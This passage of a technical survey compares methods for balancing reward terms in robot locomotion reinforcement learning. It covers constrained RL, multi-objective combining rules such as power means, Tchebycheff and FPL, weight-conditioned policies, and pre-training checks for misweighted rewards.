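On flat ground in simulation, at least one joint exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time with *CaT*, compared with 8% for the team's own version of P3O. The tracking reward was also 15% higher with *CaT*, which needs no extra critic or multiplier and changes only a few lines of ordinary PPO code. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) also limits the probability of violations, and transfers a walking policy from simulation to Bolt, a real two-legged robot with point feet.

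Like P3O, *CaT* gives the policy no reason to reduce a quantity that is already within its limit. Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, therefore start the penalty at 70% of the limit. Between 70% and 100%, the termination probability is

δ = p × (1 − (1 − u)²),

where u rises from 0 to 1 over that range. For the upper body of their Unitree G1 humanoid, p is 0.5. At 73% of the limit, δ is already 0.095, so the policy loses almost a tenth of its future reward for a single step. In practice this makes the limit stricter, and below 70% the quantity still has no effect on training.

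Panchal and colleagues set separate limits for different parts of the body. For example, the action rate, which measures how fast the motor commands change, may reach 20 rad/s in the legs and waist but only 5 rad/s in the arms. They chose these values by measuring an existing walking policy. They kept the lower-body limits near its normal range and tightened the others. On the real robot, the upper-body action rate was 2.5 times lower than with a conventional smoothness reward.

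In simulation, the average upper-body action rate was 1.63 with *CaT*, 0.83 with the new method but no early penalty, and 0.65 with the penalty included. The early penalty therefore accounts for only a small part of the improvement over *CaT*, and its effect was smaller than the variation between runs. The separate limits for the upper body probably matter more.

### Limits that a robot cannot meet

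An engineer can accidentally set a limit that the robot can't meet while doing its task. Suppose a robot needs at least 110 W to walk and 44 W to stand, and the limit on average power is 100 W. If the robot can alternate, it can walk about 85% of the time and stand for the rest. If the limit applies at every step, the robot can meet it only by standing still. A multiplier would keep rising as long as the robot walked, until the penalty outweighed the task reward and the policy ignored the speed command.

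An untrained robot falls, jerks and collides, so it violates almost any set of limits. When Chane-Sane and colleagues made every violation end the episode with certainty, or used the maximum p for every constraint, the robot learned nothing and earned zero reward. They therefore made termination certain only for hard foot impacts and for knee or body collisions. For the other constraints, the largest violation had a 5% chance of ending the episode at the start of training and a 25% chance by the end.

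The barrier has a similar difficulty, because the logarithm does not exist when a quantity is above its limit. Kim and colleagues relax the limit temporarily to

max(d, J + 0.02 × d).

If the robot draws 140 W and the limit is 100 W, the temporary limit is 142 W. The barrier is steep this close to the temporary limit, so it pushes power down, and the temporary limit falls with it until it reaches 100 W. If the robot can't get below 110 W, the temporary limit stays near 112 W and training can continue. The finished policy then still breaks the original limit, and the engineer has to notice this.

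Limits that are reasonable on one terrain can conflict with the task on another. Chane-Sane and colleagues required a level body, a narrow range of hip angles and a regular stepping pattern so that the robot would walk naturally. On the real Solo-12 robot, they compared applying these style limits everywhere with applying them only on flat ground. They tested it on stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body.

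| Use of limits | Obstacles crossed | Time with excess torque |
|---|---|---|
| Style limits everywhere | 34.4% | 3.7% |
| Style limits on flat ground only | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Style limits on flat ground only, with speed tracking also a constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% |

A robot cannot climb a high platform while keeping its body level, so the first version had to break its limits or fail. The last version also counted missing the commanded speed as a violation, and the robot crossed more obstacles but exceeded its torque limit more often. Making both goals constraints doesn't remove the trade-off between them when the robot cannot satisfy both.

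Changing a limit usually requires retraining the policy. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) avoids this by imposing the constraints through a separate optimisation, so an engineer can use different limits during training and on the finished robot.

### A task made entirely of limits

Ishihara and colleagues went further and removed the reward altogether. Their robot, Sony's Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with wheels and must stand up from a random pose. Five kinds of constraint describe the task:

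- The hip angles and knee positions must end within 0.001 radians and 0.001 metres of the target.
- The robot must not fall over.
- Its body must not touch the floor.
- No hip joint may turn faster than 2 rad/s.
- The body must end almost level.

With a reward of zero, only the constraints remain in the Lagrangian, and the multipliers determine how much each constraint counts. The multiplier for falling settled early in training because the robot soon learned not to fall. The multiplier for a level body rose until about halfway through, then fell once the robot could meet that limit. The multipliers for pose, contact and joint speed kept growing.

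Without the speed constraint, peak hip speed averaged 8.9 rad/s over ten simulated runs. With all five constraints it was 1.7 rad/s, and the final tilt was less than a tenth of a degree. The body still touched the floor 0.6% of the time, although the limit was zero. A limit of zero can be awkward because contact can never be below it, so the multiplier can never fall after a violation raises it.

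The policy also worked on the real robot, which stood up from all 19 starting poses tested, including nine difficult ones with extended knees.

Five hand-made rewards failed to produce an upright pose in simulation. Ishihara and colleagues used only the pose and falling constraints in that comparison, to match the terms in the rewards. However, the five rewards differed mainly in their formula for the pose and did not test a wide range of weights, and they do not claim that no reward would work. They also point out that constraints alone poorly describe a task such as walking as fast as possible. If the engineer requires 1 m/s, training does not push the robot to go faster once it reaches that speed.

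### Protecting the task from the other terms

A constraint can also protect the task when other reward terms distract from it. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, call their method HEPO. They divide the reward into a task reward, such as whether a drawer is open, and a heuristic reward, which contains all the terms that an engineer adds to guide training. HEPO trains one policy, π_H, on the heuristic reward alone and another, π, on

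maximise J(π) + H(π) subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H),

where J is the task return and H is the heuristic return. The multiplier α turns the reward for π into (1 + α) × task reward + heuristic reward. If π has a task return of 6, π_H has 8 and the step is 0.1, α rises by 0.2. Once π does better than π_H, α falls. The two policies share their training data, so the method needs no more simulated experience than ordinary PPO.

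On 29 simulated tasks, mostly for robot hands and arms, HEPO scored 1.13 on a scale where a policy trained on the expert-written heuristic reward scores about 1. Its estimated probability of beating that policy was 62%. A policy trained on the sum of the task reward and the heuristic reward scored 0.84.

HEPO's advantage was larger with poorer rewards. Twelve graduate students each wrote a heuristic reward for opening a cabinet with a robot arm. HEPO did clearly better than ordinary PPO with nine of these rewards. Two of the other three had a sign error that rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet, and no method learned the task from either.

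HEPO does not protect torque or smoothness, because these belong to the heuristic reward. If α rises to 3, the task reward has four times its original weight, so a torque penalty has a quarter of its former influence relative to the task. One student gave the penalty on actions a weight of 1, compared with 7.5 in the expert's reward. With the student's reward, HEPO still opened the cabinet better than a policy trained on the expert's reward, but the score did not measure how violently the arm moved. To keep a policy from neglecting torque, an engineer would need to constrain torque separately.

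### Violations during training

A multiplier that starts near zero needs many updates to become large enough, and the robot breaks the limit in the meantime. This does no harm in a simulator, but a heavy robot that learns on real hardware can damage itself. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, therefore calculate the weights afresh at every step. Their method, ROGER, uses the ratio of each penalty Rᵢ to its threshold τᵢ:

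Δ = min(1, (R₁/τ₁)² + (R₂/τ₂)² + …)

The task has a weight of 1 − Δ. The penalties share the remaining weight Δ in proportion to their squared ratios.

Suppose the thresholds for roll (sideways tilt) and pitch (forward or backward tilt) are both 0.2 radians, about 11°. If roll is 0.1 and pitch is 0.05, the squared ratios are 0.25 and 0.0625, and Δ is 0.3125. The weights are then

- task: 1 − 0.3125 = 0.6875
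- roll: 0.25
- pitch: 0.0625

If roll reaches 0.2 radians, Δ becomes 1 and the task no longer counts toward the reward. In practice, ROGER estimates each penalty with a margin of three standard deviations for random variation, so it can act before the robot reaches the threshold.

Unlike a multiplier, this rule penalises a quantity even when it is below its limit. When the quantity is at a third of its threshold, a single penalty already has a ninth of the total weight. In a simulated one-legged hopper, Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong set the torque threshold to the largest torque possible. The robot could not exceed that limit, so a multiplier would have stayed at zero. ROGER reduced average torque by 57% compared with the simulator's standard reward, and the robot hopped 20% farther. When they left out either the torque or the tilt penalty, that quantity stayed at about its level under the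 standard reward.

A later experiment simulated a 60 kg Unitree B1 quadruped, with a reward for forward speed and penalties on roll and pitch. Each method had more than ten training runs of 500 short episodes. PDO uses the multiplier update, while CRPO switches from training on the task to reducing a penalty whenever that penalty exceeds its limit.

| Method | Tilt during training | Violations | Final speed (m/s) |
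|---|---|---|---|
| Speed reward only | over 30° | estimated probability 0.85 | about 0.6 |
| Well-tuned fixed penalty | below 10° | 3 in 25,000 steps | about 0.3 |
| PDO | about 20° | estimated probability 0.02 | not stated |
| CRPO | within the limits | 0 in 25,000 steps | about 0.3 |
| ROGER | within the limits, with one exception | 1 in 50,000 steps | 0.6 |

The robot trained on speed alone clearly neglected its tilt, but tilting did not make the trained robot faster. ROGER reached the same speed without tilting, so the speed reward gave the robot no incentive to stay level.

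After a search over possible weights, the fixed penalty also kept the robot within its limits, so ordinary weights can be safe if they are tuned well. The fixed penalty may have slowed the robot because its weight is the same at a harmless tilt of 2° as at a dangerous one, whereas ROGER's penalty almost disappears at 2°. With longer training, the robot might also have become as fast under the fixed penalty as under ROGER. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong say the robot was 50% faster with ROGER than with the fixed penalty or CRPO, but by their own figures it was about twice as fast.

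The method then trained a real B1 from scratch in five trials of almost an hour each, including pauses to turn the robot around. The robot never fell, its tilt stayed below 10°, and it reached 0.3 m/s after about 40 minutes. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong recommend ROGER for learning on real robots and suggest that simulation may be preferable when violations during training are acceptable.

The theoretical results for ROGER assume that the best policy has penalties close to zero and that small changes in the policy have small effects. A tilt penalty roughly fits the first assumption, but a torque penalty does not, because a robot cannot walk without torque. The hopper violated both assumptions, and ROGER still improved the hopper's average behaviour but did not reliably prevent falls.

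On flat ground, the real B1 learned to take short steps and barely lift its feet. This helped it stay level while it was still trying random movements, and neither the reward nor the limits covered foot clearance.

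## Do other ways of combining terms prevent neglect?

A weighted sum lets a high score on one term make up for a score of zero on another, which is why no weights select the balanced gait in the earlier three-gait example. Other formulas limit this. For example, if a reward multiplies speed by efficiency, a robot with zero efficiency gets zero reward, however fast it walks.

### Products, minimums and distances

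The simplest alternatives to a sum are the product of the scores and the smallest score. A *power mean* covers the range between the ordinary average and the minimum:

M = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The power mean of non-negative scores is their average when p = 1. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product. As p falls further, it approaches the smallest score. When p is zero or less, a single score of zero makes the mean zero.

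The *Tchebycheff distance* starts from an ideal point z, such as a perfect score on every term, which no policy can reach. It is the largest weighted shortfall from that point:

D = the largest of wᵢ(zᵢ − xᵢ).

Training minimizes D, so it targets whichever term is furthest behind. The table shows the three gaits' scores under each rule, with equal weights and an ideal point of (1, 1).

| Rule | Fast (1, 0) | Balanced (0.45, 0.45) | Efficient (0, 1) |
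|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Power mean, p = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Power mean, p = −1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Tchebycheff distance (lower is better) | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.5 |

Every rule except the average selects the balanced gait, and so does any power mean with p below about 0.87. The engineer can still express a preference through the Tchebycheff weights. The balanced gait has the smallest distance when speed has between about 35% and 65% of the total weight, and outside that range one of the extreme gaits does. Qiu and colleagues compare three ways of combining objectives and choose the Tchebycheff method for multi-objective reinforcement learning.

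These rules work against neglect because their exchange rates shift in favor of the lower-scoring term. Suppose speed is at 0.8 and efficiency at 0.2. With an average, a small gain in efficiency is worth the same as an equal gain in speed. With the geometric mean, it is worth 4 times as much, and with p = −1, 16 times. With the minimum, only the gain in efficiency counts.

The product and the minimum respond differently to a change of unit. Recording efficiency as a percentage multiplies every product by 100, which leaves the ranking of the gaits unchanged. With the same change, the minimum would almost always be the speed score, so the robot could ignore efficiency until it fell below 1%.

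The earlier distinction between judging single runs and judging averages also matters here, because with a non-linear formula the score of the average outcome generally differs from the average score (*gTLO*, 2022). Alternating between fast and efficient runs gives average scores of (0.5, 0.5), which beat the balanced gait under every rule in the table.

*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that maximising the smallest average return is equivalent to finding the weights that make the best achievable weighted return as low as possible. For the three gaits, that lowest value is 0.5, which occurs when speed and efficiency have equal weights. The smaller average score of the half-and-half mixture is also 0.5, so maximising the smallest average can select that mixture. An engineer who needs both speed and efficiency on every run therefore has to apply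 the minimum to each run instead.

### Fulfillment Priority Logic

El Mabsout and colleagues built Fulfillment Priority Logic (FPL), a small language for writing rewards, from power means. The engineer scales every reward term so that 0 means complete failure and 1 means complete success. A critic with one output per term predicts the return for each. Multiplying each predicted return by 1 − γ puts it back on the scale from 0 to 1. With γ at 0.99, for example, a predicted return of 60 becomes 0.6. The FPL formula combines these scaled returns, and the policy update raises the result.

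Combining long-run values lets the robot do badly on one term briefly if that helps it do well on all of them later. A robot that alternates quickly between a fast gait and an efficient one also scores about 0.5 on both terms, more than the balanced gait does. This holds even for quantities that do not average out, such as hard impacts.

The language has four operations, including *and*, *not* and *or*. *And* is a power mean with p at zero or below, and *not* is 1 minus the score. *Or* is 1 minus the power mean of the scores' shortfalls from 1, so it favours whichever score is already higher. El Mabsout and colleagues observe that an ordinary average behaves more like *or* than *and* when two goals compete, and the three gaits show the same thing.

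The fourth operation, the priority offset, makes a term less urgent. A positive offset δ changes a score x to

(x + δ) / (1 + δ).

An offset of 0.5 raises a score of 0 to 0.33 and leaves a score of 1 unchanged. An engineer might combine speed and efficiency with the geometric mean and give efficiency an offset of 0.5. A small gain in speed then raises the reward more than an equal gain in efficiency, as long as the speed score is less than the efficiency score plus 0.5. If efficiency is zero, training favours speed until the speed score reaches 0.5. The offset thus acts as a curriculum without any change to the reward during training.

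A high combined score also guarantees a minimum for every term. If n terms have a power mean of y, no term can be lower than

(n(yᵖ − 1) + 1)^(1/p).

For two terms, p = −2 and a combined score of 0.9, the paper reports a guaranteed minimum of 0.38, but the formula gives about 0.825. The formula gives 0.38 when the combined score is 0.5. The next table applies the formula to a combined score of 0.9 with two terms and with fourteen, the number of terms in the published Go2 reward.

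| Rule | Lowest possible score, 2 terms | Lowest possible score, 14 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.80 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| Power mean, p = −1 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Power mean, p = −2 | 0.825 | 0.48 |

With two terms and a score this high, an ordinary average prevents neglect almost as well as the power mean. The power mean helps mainly when there are many terms, because an average of fourteen terms can reach 0.9 even when one of them is zero.

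Offsets weaken the guarantee against neglect. For a simulated moon lander, El Mabsout and colleagues combine five terms and give fuel an offset of 0.5. With the geometric mean, a lander that ignores fuel entirely but does everything else perfectly scores 0.80, when it would score zero without the offset.

The paper claims up to 500% better sample efficiency than soft actor-critic, meaning its method needs far fewer simulated training steps to reach a set score. The tests used four standard simulated tasks (a pendulum, a reaching arm, a one-legged hopper and a moon lander), with ten training runs each. The paper's table compares the method with DDPG, which it extends, and CrossQ, a newer algorithm designed to learn from few steps.

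| Task | Target score | Steps with FPL | Steps with CrossQ | Steps with DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon lander | 200 | 20,000 | 36,000 | 128,000 |
| Hopper | 2,000 | 27,400 | 66,600 | 154,400 |

The method was about six times as fast as DDPG on these tasks but only about twice as fast as CrossQ. El Mabsout and colleagues acknowledge that its final performance is lower, so its advantage is in early training.

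The clearest evidence about neglect comes from the hopper. Its original reward is its forward speed plus 1 per step for staying upright, minus a small action penalty. Without FPL, the hopper often stood still and collected about 1,000. After 48,000 steps, the average original reward was 2,289 with FPL and 750 without it, and the FPL formula gave standing still a score of 0.00004. But the FPL version also rewarded the speed of every limb, while the original reward measured only forward speed, so the improvement may come partly from the new terms. The neglected quantity was speed, and the target scores came from the original rewards, so these experiments provide little evidence about torque or impacts.

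### What the new formulas cost

When each term is scaled to between 0 and 1, the choice of scale determines how the terms trade off against each other. Take the earlier motor, which can deliver 40 N m but overheats when it sustains 15 N m. An engineer could define its torque score as 1 − torque/40 or as 1 − torque/15. At 10 N m, the first definition gives 0.75 and the second gives 0.33. If a geometric mean combines this score with speed, a slight cut in torque from that point counts six times as much relative to speed under the second definition. El Mabsout and colleagues warn that badly chosen scales distort the priorities, so the engineer must now use judgement to choose the scales instead of the weights.

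Exponents can also reintroduce weights. For the pendulum, the published formula squares the angle score before combining it with the score for low effort. In a geometric mean, this gives the angle twice as much influence as effort.

A worse difficulty arises when a term is stuck at zero. Suppose the engineer cuts the torque score off at zero for any torque above 15 N m, and an untrained robot exceeds that in every gait it tries. The product of the speed and torque scores is then always zero, so the robot gets no learning signal for walking faster or for reducing torque from 30 to 20 N m. A priority offset of 0.1 would raise the torque score to 0.09, so walking faster would increase the reward again.

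When a score is just above zero, the geometric mean has the opposite problem. If one score is 1 and the other is 0.0001, raising the second by a tiny amount increases the mean by 50 times as much, so a small error in the critic's prediction can dominate the update. El Mabsout and colleagues found their method sensitive to such errors. In a hopper test designed to be harder for the critic, its predictions were off by an average of 0.627 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a training loss that pulled the predictions towards the returns the robot actually received reduced the error to 0.146.

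### A Tchebycheff method on a ground robot

The Tchebycheff distance also leaves some terms without a signal, because it depends only on the term that is furthest behind and the others contribute nothing to the update. When a different term falls furthest behind, the update changes direction abruptly. Murillo-González and colleagues warn that a network can forget what it learned about a term while that term receives no signal.

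Their method, PASTA, uses a smoothed distance. It first scales the returns to between 0 and 1 using the lowest and highest values seen so far, and places the ideal point slightly above 1. Each term then receives a share of the learning signal in proportion to

exp(wᵢ(zᵢ − xᵢ) / μ),

where μ controls the smoothing. Suppose speed is at 0.9 and efficiency at 0.5, the ideal is 1.1 for both, and the weights are equal. With μ at 0.05, efficiency gets 98% of the signal and speed gets 2%. With μ at 1, the split is 55% to 45%.

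PASTA also divides 15% of the signal equally among the terms, which raises the share for speed in the first case from 2% to 9%. It lowers μ during training but raises it again when too many pairs of terms have conflicting gradients.

Murillo-González and colleagues tested the method on a wheeled robot that had to find objects, explore an area and stay out of sight. They trained it with eight sets of weights, five times each. Their main measure, hypervolume, is the size of the region of outcomes that the policies match or beat. For a single policy, as El Mabsout and colleagues note, hypervolume equals the product of the scores, so it tends to favour balanced outcomes.

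| Method | Hypervolume |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.199 |
| Plain Tchebycheff distance | 0.122 |
| Smoothed distance, best fixed μ | 0.200 |
| PASTA | 0.291 |
| PASTA with μ fixed at 5 | 0.290 |
| PASTA without gradient correction | 0.187 |

The plain distance did worse than the weighted sum, although in theory it can reach outcomes that the sum cannot. With smoothing, it only matched the sum. PASTA did much better, but the last two rows suggest that the distance was not the main reason. Adjusting μ during training added almost nothing to the average. Most of the gain disappeared when the team removed the gradient correction, which resembles the one Munn and colleagues use for walking and manipulation.

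The published update rule suggests the same conclusion. The shares determine how much the critic's training emphasizes predicting each term, but the policy is updated using the unweighted sum of the corrected gradients, so the distance affects the policy only indirectly. PASTA also had a higher hypervolume overall on two tasks with small quadrotors, but these results do not isolate the effect of the distance either.

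### Limiting how far each term moves the policy

Another approach keeps the terms separate until the policy update. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) presents MO-MPO, a method that computes a proposed change to the policy for each term. The engineer limits the size of each proposed change.

A separate critic for each term k estimates Q, the return from taking action a in the current state. The program then makes the actions that are good for that term more likely:

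new probability ∝ old probability × exp(Q / η).

A small η produces a large change. The program chooses η to keep the average difference between the new and old probabilities within a limit εₖ. It measures this difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. Finally, it trains one policy to match all the proposals as closely as possible.

Suppose a robot is equally likely to land softly or hard. The distribution proposed for the contact-force term can raise the probability of a soft landing to 57% when ε is 0.01, and to 53% when ε is 0.002. These probabilities are the same whether a soft landing improves the term by 0.001 or by 1,000, because η adjusts to the scale. A torque penalty recorded in the wrong unit would therefore have the same influence as one in the right unit.

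Abdolmaleki and colleagues showed this in a choice between three actions with two objectives. When they multiplied the first objective by 20, a policy trained on a weighted sum switched to the action best for that objective, even when the weights were 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second. MO-MPO kept its original choices.

This independence of scale has the same drawbacks as standardising each reward term separately. The limits don't fix how much of one term offsets a given amount of another, and a noisy term can still influence the policy up to its limit. The engineer also has to choose the limits. Abdolmaleki and colleagues usually set them between 0.001 and 0.1 and give the task a larger limit than the penalties, because otherwise the robot may learn to do nothing. A limit of zero removes a term's influence.

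Their test with a simulated robot hand concerns contact force more directly. The hand had to press a block with more than 5 N or turn a dial, and a "pain" penalty discouraged it from hitting objects at high speed. Policies trained on a weighted sum quickly learned either to do the task or to avoid pain, but not both. Halfway through training on the block, the hypervolume was 15.6 with MO-MPO and 14.3 with the weighted sum, but by the end the gap had narrowed to 16.4 against 16.2. For the dial, the final hypervolume was 15.4 with MO-MPO and 14.4 with the weighted sum. MO-MPO had a slight advantage because the team tried 15 settings for it and only 10 for the weighted sum, and adding policies can increase the hypervolume but never reduce it.

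The gap was larger for a simulated running humanoid when the team multiplied the energy penalty by ten and kept the same three weights. Policies trained on a weighted sum no longer ran well, while those trained with MO-MPO still ran well. The test shows that MO-MPO tolerates a badly scaled penalty. It doesn't show that a weighted sum cannot handle energy, because dividing the weight by about ten would have largely undone the change. On a task that involved imitating recorded human motion, the weighted sum had the larger hypervolume, which Abdolmaleki and colleagues attribute to policies that gave one objective too much or too little priority.

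They also trained a real Sawyer arm to insert a peg into a hole while keeping the forces at its wrist low. Throughout training, MO-MPO did as well at the task as the weighted sum that favoured the task, and kept forces as low as the one that favoured low force. This is encouraging, but it comes from one training run per method and only two sets of weights.

### Policies that take the weights as an input

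An engineer who doesn't know the right weights before training can train a policy for many weights at once. The network receives the weights as an extra input, and changing them changes the robot's behaviour without retraining.

Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025), in *AMOR*, did this for a two-legged robot and a simulated humanoid that imitate recorded movements. The reward has seven groups of terms. Six measure how closely the body follows the recording, and the seventh measures smoothness. Each training episode uses a random set of seven weights that add up to 1. The critic predicts a return for each group, and a version of PPO multiplies each group's advantage by its weight and adds the results.

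Training took about five days for each character. The team then adjusted the weights on the physical robot. With equal weights, its joints jittered much more during a dance than they did in simulation, and a higher smoothness weight reduced the jitter. A double pirouette needed a high weight on velocity to start the spin and a higher weight on smoothness to finish it. Finding these weights took about a day, less than a single new training run.

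This addresses a weakness of every method that fixes the balance in simulation, because the engineer can listen to the real motors or measure their temperature and respond at once. However, the smoothness group combines four terms in fixed ratios: torque, joint acceleration and two measures of how quickly the motor commands change. If torque counts for too little within the group, the engineer can't use the seven weights to increase it without also increasing the other three.

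Training also rarely covers extreme preferences. With seven random weights that add up to 1, smoothness gets more than half the total in only one episode in 64. A policy that must work for every set of weights also learns more slowly. At equal weights, AMOR earned less total reward than an ordinary PPO policy trained only for those weights, although Alegre and colleagues expect longer training to narrow the gap.

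A second network can choose the weights. Alegre and colleagues trained one to choose weights that make the humanoid's motion hard to distinguish from the recordings. The average joint error was 9.55°, compared with 10.02° for equal weights. They did not compare the network with the best fixed weights, which might have achieved some of the same improvement.

### Carrying unsecured boxes

*Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a Unitree Go2 carrying two loose boxes stacked on a flat board on its back. The board has no rim, and the robot has no sensor for the boxes. Walking fast can shake the boxes off, but protecting them too carefully can keep the robot from climbing a slope.

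The method, PAMORT, divides the reward into a movement group and a load group. It standardises the rewards in each group separately and trains one policy for all weightings of the two. A second network, the weight adjuster, then sets the weighting every 0.08 seconds based on the robot's own motion. In a run over a 44% slope, the weighting on the load rewards was about 0.95 while the robot stood still, 0.5 to 0.7 as it began to walk on flat ground, 0.8 during the climb and 0.9 on the way down.

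The real robot climbed and descended two slopes and two steps, ten times each with two boxes and ten with three. Three of the four obstacles were harder than any in training.

| Load | Fixed weights | PAMORT |
|---|---|---|
| Two boxes, as in training | 65.0% | 87.5% |
| Three boxes | 70.0% | 82.5% |
| All 80 trials | 67.5% | 85.0% |

A difference of 14 successes in 80 trials is unlikely to be chance if the trials are independent. But the trials compare only two trained policies, and the first stage of PAMORT's training used twice as many simulated robots and graphics cards as the baseline's. In simulation, PAMORT's advantage was smaller (for two boxes, 68.7% against the baseline's 65.0%), and it did worse than the baseline when walking down slopes.

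The weight adjuster also did not beat well-chosen fixed weights. Namura and colleagues tried many fixed weightings of the same policy and picked the best for each terrain and load after seeing the results. These weightings succeeded in 73.8% of simulated trials, compared with 69.9% for the adjuster. The adjuster's advantage is that nobody has to know the terrain in advance or search for the weights. When a weighting gave the load a weight below 0.4, the robot often dropped the boxes early and scored lower on both groups.

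Adjusting the balance between two groups of terms can make a policy neglect a quantity within one of them. PAMORT's movement group contains the penalties on torque, joint acceleration and contact force as well as the reward for following the commanded speed. When the weight on the load rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the torque penalty's influence relative to the load falls to a ninth of its earlier value. A robot could then strain its motors to keep the boxes level, and the trials would not have shown this because they recorded only whether it arrived with its load. Torque could have its own group, but Namura and colleagues expect training to become increasingly difficult with four or more groups.

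Most policies with adjustable weights still add the weighted terms, as in AMOR, PAMORT and *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control*. *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which develops another multi-objective version of PPO, acknowledges that adding the terms prevents its method from finding outcomes where the trade-off curve dents inward. Alegre and colleagues consider the curve typically convex in robot control, which would mean it has no such dents.

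In the three-gait example, however, even a perfectly trained policy of this kind would produce only the fast gait or the efficient gait, whatever weights it received.

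## How can one tell that a policy is ignoring a quantity?

The total reward does not show whether a policy is ignoring torque, because a high reward for speed tracking can offset a large torque penalty. An engineer can test the reward before training by calculating which outcomes would earn the most. After training, the engineer can measure the torque, retrain with different weights, or examine what the critic has learned.

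### Comparing outcomes before training

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely, mostly with help from the papers' authors. For nine of the ten rewards, they could calculate the returns for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that stays parked. The car that crashed had a higher return than the parked car under seven of those nine rewards.

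One of the seven came with CARLA, a driving simulator. The reward is 1 for every metre of progress, minus 0.00002 times the collision damage, which ranges from 0 to 1. The worst possible damage therefore cancels the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress.

The other two rewards put the crash below staying parked, but that doesn't show how much risk they make worthwhile. To find out, Knox and colleagues calculate the *indifference point*, the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

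p × success + (1 − p) × crash = parked.

Suppose a successful trip returns 100, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. If a trip succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash, driving and staying parked have the same expected return when 100p = 50(1 − p), so p is 1/3. Under this reward, the best policy drives whenever the chance of success is above 1/3. An engineer who would accept only one crash in 100,000 trips needs a much larger penalty. The 99,999 successful trips return almost 10 million in total, so the crash must return about −10 million to cancel them.

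One of the two more cautious rewards was for crossing road junctions. It gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds, so waiting through a 20-second episode gives a total of −1. If we ignore the time spent crossing, driving has a higher expected reward than waiting when the chance of success is above 9/11, or about 82%.

Knox and colleagues converted the indifference points into kilometres per crash and compared them with human drivers. Even the most cautious of the nine rewards made driving worthwhile for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- to 17-year-old in the United States. The teenager's crash rate is a rough estimate, but the gap is too large for this to matter much. The calculation also left out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training, so an engineer would need to include it to predict what a trained robot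 will do.

A huge crash penalty could stop a policy from learning to drive. An untrained policy crashes often, so the algorithm correctly learns that staying parked is better, and the car never gets enough practice to improve. Knox and colleagues say engineers can avoid this by starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or by starting with a small crash weight and raising it to its true value as the car improves. They add that a weight small enough to let a beginner practise would be too small once the car drives well. They left testing these remedies to later work. Freitag and colleagues' reward curriculum supports the second remedy, but it used far smaller penalties.

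A penalty of this size also makes the return very noisy. At one crash in 100,000 trips, the return has a standard deviation of about 32,000, while a successful trip earns 100. The critic would need very many trips to detect a small improvement in driving.

The same kind of comparison can expose a torque weight that is too small. Suppose an engineer uses Sabatini and colleagues' reward for the G1 humanoid, which penalises torque very lightly, to compare two gaits:

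| Gait | Speed error (m/s) | Torque at each of 12 joints (N m) | Tracking reward | Torque penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 0.1 | 100 | 0.961 | 0.018 | 0.943 |
| Cool | 0.2 | 50 | 0.852 | 0.005 | 0.848 |

The hot gait gets a higher reward than the cool gait, although it makes the motors produce four times as much heat. An engineer who would choose the cool gait therefore knows before training that the reward terms are weighted incorrectly.

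People can also score a reward on many such comparisons at once. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. An expert ranks several outcomes, and the reward gives its own ranking. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

The coefficient is 1 when the reward's ranking matches the expert's and −1 when the two are opposite. In one example, a successful drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A policy that succeeds on 90% of trips and crashes on the rest has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. If the expert considers a 10% risk of crashing unacceptable but agrees with the rest of the ranking, the two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and the coefficient is 0.67.

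Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between rewards for the hungry-and-thirsty agent that Booth and colleagues had used. Their success rate at picking a reward that trained a good policy rose by 41% when they had the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Writing a reward is harder than choosing one, and in a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), participants who tuned rewards with the coefficient still revised them 40 times.

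A policy can ignore a quantity even when the coefficient is high. If all the outcomes the expert ranks have similar torque, the coefficient does not test the torque weight. The coefficient also counts every pair equally, so a reward can get one disastrous comparison wrong and still score well. The expert should therefore rank pairs in which speed improves but torque gets worse, close to the point where the choice becomes difficult.

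Comparisons also cannot help with a quantity that nobody considers. Knox and colleagues recommend listing everything that matters and checking that the reward measures it. For a car, their list includes wear, fuel, passenger comfort and effects on people outside.

### Logging physical quantities

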